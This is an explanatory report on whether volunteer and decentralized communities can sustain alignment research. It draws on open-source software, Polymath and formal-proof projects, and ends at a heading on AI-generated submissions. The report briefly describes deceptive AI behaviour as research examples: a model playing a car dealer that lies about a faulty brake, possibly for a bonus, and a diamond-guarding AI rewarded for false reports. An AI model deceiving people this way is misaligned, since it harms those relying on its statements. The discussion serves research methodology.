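# Can Volunteer and Decentralized Communities Sustain Alignment Research?

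## Who does volunteer alignment research, and on what terms

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Many are employed by companies, universities and non-profit institutes. Others write, code and run experiments in the evenings without pay, hold ten-week fellowships early in their careers, or live on short grants with no employer. It is an open question whether communities of such people can keep producing work that others rely on. Most of the systematic evidence about volunteer effort comes from outside alignment research, chiefly from open-source software, Wikipedia and volunteer science.

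Some of the work is conceptual and can be done with pen and paper. In 2021, for example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed a problem called "eliciting latent knowledge." An AI guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks right. The AI may have detected that the diamond is gone, but its trainers see only the picture, so they would reward it for saying the diamond is still there. The problem is how to train the AI to report that the diamond is gone.

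Experimental work needs models and compute, the processor time used to train or run them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute that grew out of a chat server, develops safeguards for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Anyone who downloads such a model can also retrain it to remove a safeguard. Testing a safeguard therefore takes compute, because experimenters have to retrain the model as an attacker would and measure whether the safeguard survives. EleutherAI also built the Evaluation Harness, a program that gives different language models the same test questions and scores the answers in the same way, so that results from different groups are comparable. EleutherAI says it has become the standard tool for measuring open models.

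### Pay and employment

Working without pay is different from working without a common employer, though discussions of volunteer research often conflate the two. A volunteer is someone who contributes without pay for that work, so an engineer at an AI company who spends Sundays on a community project is a volunteer there. A decentralized community is a set of people who work on shared problems with no common employer and no manager who assigns tasks, though some of them may well be paid for the work. For example, two researchers on separate grants who trade drafts every week are paid but have no boss. A student on an unpaid team project, by contrast, may have a project lead who sets the question and divides up the work.

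Being unpaid and lacking a common employer cause different problems. Unpaid people run out of time, usually when they have to attend to a job, an exam or a child. People without a common employer may have plenty of time, but nobody is responsible for noticing that a dull task, such as answering bug reports, has gone undone for a month. A grant helps with the shortage of time but does little about the neglected tasks.

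Many projects mix the categories. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, a dozen or so regular volunteers, and collaborators at other institutions, who all share one chat server with no strong separation between them. The paid core of a mostly volunteer project is the few people who are paid to keep it running. The term fits EleutherAI only loosely, because its staff now slightly outnumber its regular volunteers. A maintainer reviews and accepts contributions and is responsible for a project's upkeep, with or without pay.

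Individuals also move between these positions. One researcher took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, while working in industry and raising children, and hoped at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. The researcher's first original ideas were bad, by their own account. They blogged about better ones in their free time for a year or so, then applied for a grant, but the fund rejected the application. Someone passed it around, and a different funder offered money a few months later. The researcher kept their day job until then, so they never had a gap in income, but this route depended on a job that left them some energy in the evenings.

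Fellowships offer a quicker way in. MATS, a non-profit programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors at AI companies and research institutes, offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks of work, mainly in Berkeley or London, on $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Each fellow also had $8,000 a month for compute, which gives some idea of how much an unpaid experimenter would have to find elsewhere. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

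In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Only 72 people replied, fewer than half of those eligible. They were also looking back on a short programme that had gone well for most of them, so their answers are weak evidence about who would work unpaid for two years.

Independent researchers have no employer and usually live on short grants or savings. They choose their own research questions, but they alone are responsible for finding feedback, collaborators and the next grant, and for setting deadlines. Institutes would like to hire people who can set a good research agenda alone, and the rest will struggle without the supervision that a doctorate or a team provides. People who stay independent for long tend to have a specific reason, such as having an agenda that no organization hosts or being unwilling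 to move to another city. Many others work independently between jobs or before their first one. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently and 49% had a job or internship in it. According to the programme's announcement for summer 2026, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows over four years, but MATS does not separate the employed from the independent in that figure.

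Researchers without an employer still need money, and it comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Even if everyone in a community has a separate grant, the community can still depend on a single funder.

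Salaried staff have colleagues, compute and, inside the AI companies, some access to models that outsiders cannot examine, but they give up some control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances, with little about rigor. An unpaid blogger has no such reviewers to object to an unwelcome finding or catch an error.

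### Where the work happens

EleutherAI discusses research and coordinates its projects on a public Discord chat server that dates from 2020. The server caters to people who already do research, and EleutherAI asks learners mainly to observe. AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme, now run online, in which small teams work with a project lead for a few months. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, groups it with three mentored programmes, MATS, SPAR and Pivotal, and treats their project lists as bets on what the next researchers should learn.

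LessWrong is a discussion forum that grew up around the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning, and many alignment researchers post their findings there first. It was the most common place of publication among the alumni MATS surveyed. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. Membership depends on the trust of existing members, which a newcomer can earn by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in the field is not enough, as Transformer notes, so volunteers and company scientists face roughly the same entry requirements.

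At research hackathons, teams pick a question, work on it, and submit a short report within a few days, often over a weekend. The non-profit Apart Research organizes many of them. Volunteers also help write information sites such as AI Safety Info, which answers newcomers' questions. Starting a site is easy, and most of the effort comes afterwards. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field's organizations, mentions many sites that people enthusiastically launched over a weekend and then abandoned.

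### How many people

Headcounts usually cover all of AI safety, which includes security, misuse and often policy as well as alignment. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in governance and other non-technical work. A September 2025 recount by the same author gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, or roughly 1,100 in all.

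These figures are rough. The 2025 figures came from listing organizations and making an informed guess at each one's staff from its team page and LinkedIn. A member of one Berkeley group put its technical staff at about 18 where the table had 10, and Apart Research appeared in the table twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A larger gap is that the figures leave out university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. An automated reading of papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, found 999 on AI safety. Of the 954 with retrievable full text, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organization or funder. The search will have missed some links, but dedicated organizations clearly account for a minority of these papers.

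Such counts include hardly any volunteers. Twenty people who each give two hours a week add up to one full-time equivalent, which a count built from staff pages would probably miss. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor who was compiling a headcount for MATS in spring 2026, describe the same problem. Contractors, including the author, appeared in no organization's total, while one funder with senior roles at four organizations could be counted four times.

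No sound current figure exists for the share of alignment researchers who are independent. The closest is from 2022, when *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reviewed everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months and classed some 80 people, a little over a quarter of its technical total, as "other". That group also included academics and participants in training programmes, so independents made up less than a quarter of everyone counted, and perhaps much less. The 2025 tables include a few one-person entries but no row for independents. The 29% figure for MATS alumni covers only people fresh from one fellowship, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

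### Two tests

In this report, alignment research counts as serious if other researchers check it and build on it. A volunteer community sustains such research if it keeps producing it for years and continues to do so after its founders leave.

Work counts as checked if someone outside the project tried to find faults in it by rerunning the code, repeating the experiment, or writing an objection that needed an answer. Approval on a forum such as LessWrong (LW) is a much lower bar. One alumnus told MATS they did not want to "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion". Work can be checked without formal peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and overworked computer science reviewers increasingly hand their reviewing to chatbots, as Transformer points out.

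It matters who checks alignment research. Much of the field lives and works in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its circles of researchers, funders and friends overlap. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, keep rediscovering known methods. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. A check by a housemate who shares the author's expectations is therefore worth less than one by a sceptical stranger. Most of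 the people in these examples are paid, so the problem isn't specific to volunteers, but volunteers have fewer ways around it because strangers have less reason to read their work.

To sustain research, a community must last, but its members can change. A programme whose participants all leave after three months can meet this standard if another cohort arrives and someone other than the founder can run it. A gifted blogger who posts for ten years does not meet it, because one person is not a community. The founders' departure is informative because, while they are present, an outsider can hardly tell whether the group is doing the work or two energetic people are doing it for an audience.

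### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, is the best-studied case of volunteers making something that others depend on. This is mainly because most projects keep a public log of each change, with its author and date. Researchers can use these logs to see, across thousands of projects, who did the work, when a contributor stopped, and whether anyone took over. Alignment communities leave less complete records, in forum posts, chat messages and shared documents, and there are few such communities to compare.

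The comparison with software has two limits. First, mistakes can be harder to find in research. A faulty change to a program may crash it or fail an automated test within minutes, and a maintainer can reject the change without knowing anything about the contributor. An argument about how some future AI would behave can be fluent, well received and mistaken, and finding the mistake may take an expert longer than the argument took to write. Second, a company whose product relies on a free library has a reason to repair it when its author loses interest, whereas people who read an alignment paper seldom lose anything they would notice if the line of research stops.

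Both differences favor software, so a survival rate from open-source projects is more likely to overstate the survival of alignment communities than to understate it. The gap is smallest for tools such as the Evaluation Harness, which is software and has users who notice when it breaks. The gap is widest for conceptual work, although an abandoned essay stays readable without the upkeep a program needs as the systems around it change. A research community that loses its people keeps its old results but can no longer correct them or produce new ones.

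## Which tasks can be split among volunteers

In an open-source project, hundreds of strangers can contribute to one working program without anyone having to assign the work. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002) tried to explain how this is possible, and which kinds of work allow it, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist, and to the mascot of Linux, an operating system that programmers around the world build together, many of them unpaid.

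### Benkler's argument

Coase argued that firms exist, even though people could in principle buy every task from each other, because using a market has costs. The buyer has to specify each task, agree on terms and enforce them. An employer avoids much of this by hiring people and telling them what to do, but managing people also has costs, which grow with the firm. A firm therefore takes on work that is cheaper to manage than to buy, and stops growing when a smaller firm could organize the next piece of work for less.

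Free software fits neither a firm nor a market well, since most contributors choose their own tasks without a manager's orders or an offer of pay. Benkler called it peer production when many people work this way. He extended Coase's reasoning to argue that peer production should appear wherever it organizes a piece of work at lower cost than a market or a firm would.

The advantage he had in mind concerns information about people. How well someone does a creative task depends on their talent, experience, mood and other commitments that week, and they usually know these better than anyone else. Job titles and wages convey little of this information. Law firms, for example, pay new graduates much the same starting salary although the graduates differ widely in ability and motivation. A manager knows more than a pay scale can show, but still only part of what workers know about themselves, and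 can mostly choose only among the firm's own staff. People who pick their own tasks can use everything they know about themselves. The project can also draw on anyone who comes across it, so a larger crowd makes it more likely that someone who can solve an unusual problem will find it.

People also misjudge their own abilities. Benkler accepted this but observed that practically all successful projects have some way of weeding out bad contributions. People don't always pick the tasks a project most needs, either. Benkler's partial answer was that in a large enough crowd, someone else can redo a piece that a contributor drops.

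The argument also assumes that the necessary equipment is cheap and widely owned. For about 150 years, producing information for a large public required expensive presses, studios and transmitters, and their cost largely determined how people organized the work. Once an ordinary computer could do most of the same jobs, human creativity became the scarce input. Benkler limited his claim to those conditions. Pen-and-paper work such as the diamond problem meets them, but retraining a large model to test a safeguard may not, because of the cost of compute.

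### Three conditions

If people own the equipment, the total size of a project matters little. A 30,000-hour job would take thirty volunteers 1,000 hours each, about half a working year, but would take 30,000 volunteers only an hour each. Benkler concluded that peer production depends on how the work can be divided, and he named three properties that determine this.

- **Modularity** is how far a project divides into parts that people can do separately, without waiting for each other.
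- **Granularity** is the size of those parts, measured by the time one person needs for one of them. The smallest useful part sets the price of entry, so most parts should be small. A mix of sizes helps, because some people want to do more.
- **Integration cost** is the work of checking contributions and fitting them together.

NASA's Clickworkers project did well on all three criteria. Tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars, in sessions as short as five minutes. Volunteers worked independently, and software combined their marks and averaged out the stray ones. A novel is much less suitable. Several people can easily write a chapter each, but readers expect the chapters to fit together, and Benkler found that most collaborative fiction sites failed to achieve this.

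Averaging is only one way to integrate contributions with little effort. Linux maintainers review them in a hierarchy, users of the news site Slashdot rate each other's comments, and Wikipedia relies partly on a shared norm of objectivity. Benkler warned against rewarding whoever integrates the work with ownership of the result, because the other contributors may then lose their reason to take part.

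Benkler's account was a theory illustrated with well-chosen examples. He wrote when most of the projects were a few years old, and he noted how little systematic research existed. He gave no figures for how small the parts must be or how little effort checking them must take.

### A 400-hour project

An invented example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose a project needs 400 hours of work and one maintainer checks all of it. For each contribution, the maintainer spends half an hour opening it, working out its purpose and fitting it in, plus a tenth of the time the work itself took. With *n* tasks, checking takes 40 + *n*/2 hours in total.

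| How the work is divided | Checking per task | Checking in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks of 100 hours | 10.5 hours | 42 hours |
| 100 tasks of 4 hours | 54 minutes | 90 hours |
| 1,600 tasks of 15 minutes | 31.5 minutes | 840 hours |

A volunteer with four free hours a week finishes a 4-hour task in a week and a 100-hour task in about six months. Of 150 interested people, perhaps 100 would take a small task and two or three a large one, so at least one of the four large tasks would have no volunteer. The project also loses less work when someone quits halfway through a small task, two hours instead of fifty.

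But the maintainer's job more than doubles, from 42 hours to 90. The contributors finish in a week, but if the maintainer also has four hours a week, checking takes over five months. In the 15-minute version, checking takes more than twice as long as the work itself, so the maintainer would do better to work alone. Benkler was describing this minimum size when he wrote that a part must add more value than the effort of integrating it.

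The half hour is the main problem because every contribution requires it, however small. If a program could do the fitting and most of the checking, even 1,600 tiny tasks might be manageable. Volunteer mathematics is a test of this, because early projects relied on human readers and later ones on machines.

### Polymath

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. On 1 February he opened a problem to anyone who wanted to comment. The aim was to find an elementary proof of a combinatorics theorem whose only known proof was difficult. After six weeks Gowers announced that the participants had a convincing outline, though writing it up took closer to six months. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, counted 118 people who posted in this project, Polymath1, and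 between 57 and 199 in each of four later ones.

Contributors won acceptance by persuading the other people in the thread, who read and answered each comment. The tasks were very fine-grained, since a useful comment could take only minutes to write, but they were less modular. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), the guidelines favored a rapid exchange of informal ideas over parallel work on separate sub-tasks. So anyone who wanted to help had to keep up with the conversation.

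Polymath8's work divided more neatly. In May 2013 news spread that Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of neighboring prime numbers lie no more than 70 million apart. Polymath8 began that June to reduce that number. Its participants soon formed five groups. When one group improved an estimate, the next used it to improve its own, and the last computed the new bound. Within months they had reduced it to 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had stayed out of the project, found a simpler method that gave 600. He joined a second phase, which reduced the bound to 246 in 2014.

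*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) collects participants' impressions, published under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath. Terence Tao, the mathematician who organized the project, put the number of active participants at "perhaps a dozen or two", although 199 people posted. Participation in other projects was similarly uneven. In four of the five that Gargiulo and colleagues analyzed, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. Small tasks let many people take part, but a few still did most of the work. Many of the active people also had university jobs, so they were volunteers only in a loose sense.

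People had to do all the checking. One participant, Gergely Harcos, preferred to go through every line and saw this as acting as an early referee. Tao wrote code to confirm other people's calculations. The participants assembled the first paper from arguments in more than a dozen blog posts. It came to 163 pages, though nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research. The first phase took several months of Tao's time.

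The format did not last well. The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects, the last from April 2018. Several stalled when promising ideas ran into obstacles and participants gradually left. The mathematician Gil Kalai posted nothing on the polymath blog between February 2021 and April 2026, when he announced plans to combine Polymath with AI and mentioned a new proposal by Gowers. Much of the discussion had taken place on Gowers's and Tao's blogs, so it depended on two busy people. Still, the stalled projects left usable material. Work on the Erdős discrepancy problem stopped by the end of 2012, but its results helped solve the problem in 2015.

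### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a short table of rules. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. In 1989 two researchers found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the largest number meant showing that each of 181,385,789 machines either stops within that many steps or runs forever.

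Individuals had tried. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, published a program that by his account left only 43 machines undecided. Its code was about 6,000 lines long and undocumented, so others struggled to confirm its results. Someone else's later effort relied on 900 manual proofs that do not seem to be available anywhere. Both people may have been largely right, but nobody could build on their results with confidence.

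Tristan Stérin opened the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 as a website with a chat server. The problem is unusually easy to divide, because whether each machine stops is a separate question. Most contributors wrote "deciders", programs that recognize a whole family of machines and determine whether they stop. The project accepted a decider only after its author supplied a written proof that the method was correct and an independent contributor reproduced the program with matching results. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of people took part in the discussions. Most had no academic affiliation and were students or worked in software, and some were anonymous. They were much closer to ordinary volunteers than the Polymath mathematicians were.

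The tasks varied widely in size. An improved version of a technique from Skelet's program settled over 99.87% of the machines that were not simple loops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Chris Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that one of them never stops. Participants regarded that machine as one of the two hardest left. The project could make use of both a proof of this size and a correction to someone's code, which is the mix of sizes that Benkler recommended.

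In spring 2024 a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, released a complete proof that the number is 47,176,870. It incorporated almost all of the previous two years' work, along with many new ideas. The proof was written for Coq, a proof assistant, so others could accept it without knowing who mxdys was.

### How a proof assistant replaces trust

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Somebody first writes the definitions and the statement to prove in a formal language. A contributor then writes a proof, by hand or with the help of other software, and the proof assistant translates it into elementary steps. A small central program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the permitted axioms or theorems it has already checked. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of who wrote it.

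Readers still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For the Busy Beaver proof, the statement and its definitions fill a 121-line file that can be read without expertise in Coq. No one needs to read the remaining tens of thousands of lines, as long as Coq is sound. The first version of the check ran on a standard laptop in about 13 hours.

The community kept working after it reached its result. Blanchard and colleagues report that about 100 members of the chat server were active each month in 2025, and that work continued on the sixth number. Contributors had reduced some 33 billion machines to about 1,214 undecided ones, a few of which look as hard as famous open problems. The community had sustained its work for more than three years, but Stérin was still involved, so this doesn't yet show that it can continue without its founder.

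### The Equational Theories Project

Tao designed his next large collaboration, the Equational Theories Project, around a proof assistant from the start. It began in September 2024 and aimed to determine which algebraic laws imply which others. One such law is that *x*∘*y* always equals *y*∘*x*, where ∘ stands for any operation that combines two things into one. This law does not imply that (*x*∘*y*)∘*z* always equals *x*∘(*y*∘*z*), because taking the average of two numbers satisfies the first law but not the second. One such counterexample is enough to disprove an implication. The 4,694 simplest laws give 22,028,942 possible implications to check.

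No group of human moderators could have reviewed that many answers. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how organizers posted tasks and contributors claimed them, while software ensured that only one person held each task at a time. The contributor submitted a proof for Lean, another proof assistant. After automatic checks ran and reviewers read the proof, maintainers merged it. More than fifty people from different countries and professions contributed, and they answered the last of the 22 million questions on 14 April 2025.

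A brute-force search found 524 small counterexample tables that together settled 96.3% of the false implications, so contributors did not have to work through all 22 million implications one by one. Some of the others were much harder. The hardest took several months, and several people contributed to its Lean proof, which was just over 4,000 lines long. Many of the informal proofs contained real errors. In a Polymath thread, someone would have had to spot each error, but here a faulty proof could not pass Lean's check.

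Even with Lean, the maintainers had to review definitions, repair the automation, help people who were stuck and decide what to work on next. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of the senior scientists in a large experiment. The team was too small at first, and as a result contributors built a theory of one kind of structure before anybody noticed that Lean's standard library already had it. By then, redoing the work did not seem worthwhile. In terms of the 400-hour example, Lean removed much of the work that each extra contribution added, but not the work of running the project.

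The project had a defined end point, so a fall in activity after April 2025 would not count as failure. The team formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adopted its system for claiming tasks, and *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on machine-checked reasoning about equations, cites the project. The organizers had picked the problem because it suited a crowd, so the project's success is good evidence that easy checking lets strangers work together on a problem that divides well, but little evidence of how many research problems divide well.

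AI systems now produce many machine-checked proofs, and a proof assistant checks them the same way it checks a stranger's. Volunteers in mathematics may therefore spend less time writing proofs and more time choosing statements to prove and reading definitions.

### How much of this carries over to alignment

Some alignment work is similarly easy to check. If a volunteer adds a set of questions to the Evaluation Harness, automated tests can show whether the code runs. Anyone with the same model and settings can rerun the questions and compare the scores. Each contribution is also small and separate from the others.

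An experiment on deception is harder to check. Suppose a volunteer has a model play a car dealer, mentions a faulty brake in the instructions and promises a bonus for each sale. In 30 of 100 conversations, the model tells the buyer that the car is fine. Anyone can repeat the conversations and count these answers. But the model may have lost track of the brake, taken the exercise as fiction in which dealers lie, or misled the buyer to get the bonus. Neither the count nor a test of the code shows which explanation is right.

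The same difficulty arises with concepts. A researcher who wants an AI to report what it knows about the missing diamond needs an account of what it means for a model to know something. A definition can be precise and consistent and still describe the wrong thing. Conceptual work also tends to be harder to divide into independent pieces, because the parts of a research agenda, like those of a novel, have to fit together.

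Mathematicians face a version of this problem too. Bolan and colleagues point out that Lean checks a proof only against its stated theorem. If the statement is flawed, a verified proof of it is mathematically meaningless, and only human review can catch the mistake. For the Busy Beaver number, people had only 121 lines to judge, and the definition dated from 1962. In alignment research, however, deciding what to measure can be a large part of the work, and researchers may have to do it again for each experiment.

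Automation can remove most of the half hour spent on each contribution to the 400-hour project, but someone still has to read and judge the argument. If judging an argument takes as long as producing it, 400 hours of contributions need 400 hours of checking, regardless of task size, and the people able to do that checking could have done the research themselves.

A defender of volunteer research could reply that this sets the bar too high. Most sciences have no proof assistant and rely on replication. The Busy Beaver Challenge itself relied on independent reproduction and written arguments for two years, and nearly all of that work went into the final proof. If the code, instructions and conversations from the car experiment are public, a stranger can change one thing at a time. One volunteer could remove the bonus. Another could have a mechanic ask about the brake, and if the model tells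 the mechanic the truth, it has probably not lost track of the fault. Each variation takes an afternoon and needs no permission, and together they can rule out explanations that the original count left open.

Volunteers can also divide the work of checking a result for errors. In August 2010 mathematicians used the Polymath wiki to examine a claimed solution to the P versus NP problem in computer science, and they reached a strong consensus that its errors were probably beyond repair. It helped that they agreed on what a proof is, whereas alignment researchers have no equally settled standard for what counts as deception.

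The reply is right that replication exposes bugs, lucky samples and results that hold only for one choice of words, but replication is much less likely to expose an assumption that everyone shares. Averaging worked for the Mars craters because different people made different mistakes. If they had all mistaken the same shadow for a crater, more volunteers would not have helped. Published conversations at least allow a sceptic to apply another definition of deception to the same data, provided that one is interested and has the time.

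## What coordination and review cost

Even when a project splits easily into separate tasks, its members have to keep each other informed, and someone has to review their work. Both jobs grow with the number of people and take a larger share of a volunteer's hours than of an employee's.

### Counting the channels

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who already know the work, and each one increases the number of pairs of people who may need to talk.

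A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels of communication between pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Five people have 10 channels, 20 people have 190, and 100 people have 4,950. A group of 100 has 20 times as many people as a group of five, but almost 500 times as many channels.

Suppose each member of a group spends five minutes a week keeping in touch with each other member. In a group of 20, each person spends 95 minutes a week keeping in touch with the other 19. That is 4% of a 40-hour job but 40% of the time of a volunteer with four free hours a week. In a group of 100, the same volunteer would need more than eight hours a week.

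Large groups avoid this by splitting up. If 100 people form 20 teams of five, and only the team leads talk across teams, each team has 10 internal channels, or 200 in all. The leads have another 190 among themselves, for a total of 390 instead of 4,950. An ordinary member has four channels and spends 20 minutes a week on them. A lead has 23, which take almost two hours a week, about half of a volunteer's time. A message between ordinary members of different teams also has to pass through two leads, and either may be busy or get it wrong.

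Brooks's formula gives the number of communication channels a group could need, which is often far more than it uses. He recognized that a perfectly divisible task requires no communication between workers. Two people studying different Turing machines in the Busy Beaver Challenge could work with almost none. Two people developing one definition of deception would have to talk constantly. How much a larger group loses to coordination therefore has to be measured.

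### Do larger teams produce more per person?

Two groups of researchers with ties to the Swiss university ETH Zurich measured how output per person changes with team size in open-source projects. Sornette and colleagues found in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (2014) that it rises as teams grow, but Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported in 2016 that it falls.

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
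|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, chosen at random | 58 popular ones, each with more than 50 contributors |
| Output | Number of file edits in 5 days | Amount of text changed in 7 days |
| Team | People active in the same 5 days | Everyone who contributed in the past 295 days |
| Output per person as the team grows | Rises in 104 projects | Falls in all 58 |

In the first study, output grew on average as the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3. Doubling the number of developers therefore multiplied output by about 2.5, so each person produced about a quarter more. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to the Scholtes study, the effect faded in larger groups and disappeared by the time 30 to 50 people were active at once.

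Scholtes and colleagues chose 295 days because a developer who had been silent that long had only about a 10% chance of contributing again. With teams defined this way, the exponents Maillart and Sornette quote imply that doubling a team cut commits, or saved sets of changes, per member by about 40%. When the researchers counted only the people active in a given week, the cut was about 15%. Under the 295-day definition, someone who corrects one spelling mistake in January still counts as a team member in September. A popular project attracts many such people, so its output per member can look poor even if nobody is slowing anyone else down.

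Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, and the 2016 study left out projects of that size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each method to the other group's projects. Flaws in the methods explained more of the difference than the choice of projects did. The 2014 averages included only periods with a strong statistical relationship between team size and output, and the 2016 estimates depended heavily on the first few days of a project's life.

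Even a real rise in output per person doesn't prove that people help each other. In most projects a few developers make most of the changes, and Maillart and Sornette point out that a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If one person in 30 is exceptionally productive, a group of five has a 16% chance of including at least one, and a group of 30 has a 64% chance. The typical group of 30 would therefore produce more per person than the typical group of five, even if its members never spoke. This is a reason for a volunteer community to let many people try, but it is not much of a guide to how many should work on the same thing.

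Later studies fall between the two positions. Gut and Goldman describe one by Gote and colleagues that found slight gains in teams of fewer than 20 and losses in larger ones. Developers also produced less when more of their edits were to other people's code. Another study, limited to projects with fewer than 20 contributors, found that the gains weakened beyond ten people and were largest where a few developers did most of the work with occasional help from the rest.

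These findings support growing by adding small projects rather than adding people to an existing one. However, none of the studies measured the quality of the changes, and this limitation is more serious for research, where a long forum thread may have many participants but no argument that anyone can build on.

### Review as the bottleneck

Suppose a maintainer has 10 hours a week for review, spends 2 hours on each submission and accepts a third of submissions. The maintainer can review 5 submissions a week, so the project gains 5 contributions every three weeks. Each accepted contribution takes an average of 6 hours of review, including 4 hours spent on two rejected submissions.

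If eight submissions arrive each week and the only reviewer can handle five, the queue grows by three a week. After ten weeks, 30 submissions are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks. Recruiting more contributors lengthens the queue without increasing the number of accepted contributions. A second reviewer would double the number reviewed each week, but reviewers usually come from the small group of people who already know the project well.

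If the maintainer could have done the typical accepted task in four hours, the project loses two of the six hours each time it accepts outside help. It gets them back only if some contributors learn from the reviews, including explanations of why their work was rejected, and go on to send better work and eventually review other people's.

Volunteers can fare much worse in review than employees. *Who gets a patch accepted first?* (Pinto, Dias and Steinmacher, 2018) examined open-source projects owned by companies. It found that volunteers had up to 26 times more submissions rejected and waited 11 days on average for a decision, against 2 days for employees, as cited in *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024).

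According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2018 study used the same data as an earlier study by Dias, Steinmacher and Pinto. The data covered about 12,000 submissions to five projects (atom, electron, hubot, git-lfs and linguist), all of which began at GitHub, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Outsiders sent about 54% of the submissions and employees about 46%, so a difference in submission numbers cannot explain a 26-fold difference in rejections.

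Bias against outsiders is only one possible explanation. Employees know what the company wants before they start, and can ask a colleague whether an idea is worth pursuing. The researchers also counted anyone not employed by the project's owner as a volunteer, though some probably worked for other companies. Employees did not always get quick decisions either. Pinto and colleagues found that employees had sent 92% of the dormant submissions.

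Still, an 11-day delay matters more to a volunteer who works on Sundays than to someone who can start another task the next day. By the time the answer arrives, the volunteer may have forgotten the details or moved on. Alignment researchers at AI companies also have an advantage over outsiders because they can ask a colleague to look at a draft the same afternoon.

### Wikipedia after 2007

A community can shorten its queue by rejecting work faster, but it may lose newcomers. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia grew rapidly until 2007 and then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, a 2013 paper by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, traced much of the decline to the controls Wikipedia had developed to keep out bad edits.

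Growth had brought vandalism and careless edits, and the editors responded with programs that automatically undid obvious damage. They also built tools that let a person inspect recent edits and reverse a bad one with a click. The tools worked, and a small group of volunteers could hardly have kept up without them.

To test whether newcomers had become worse, Halfaker and colleagues read first edits from different years and judged whether each newcomer seemed to be trying to help. The share who did had barely changed since 2006, but experienced editors and their tools were undoing more of their work. Well-meaning newcomers whose first edits were undone were less likely to still be editing a few months later. People who used the rapid tools were also less likely to discuss a reversal when the newcomer asked about it.

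Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change over the same period. Editors had written most of its policies in the early years, and later proposals for change were less likely to succeed, especially those from newer editors. A newcomer in 2010 therefore faced more rules than one in 2005 and had less influence over them.

This was an observational study, so other causes may have contributed. By 2007 the encyclopedia already had articles on most of the obvious subjects, which left less for beginners to do. But a shortage of easy topics would not by itself explain why editors were reversing a larger share of sincere contributions. Nor was the stricter regime only turning away worse people, since the quality of newcomers had held steady.

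The damage was slow to appear. A reviewer who rejects a clumsy first attempt in ten seconds saves time that day, but the project may lose someone who could have become an experienced editor three years later. Nobody can count the people who would have stayed, so a community under pressure tends to judge a filter by how much bad work it stops.

### AI-generated submissions

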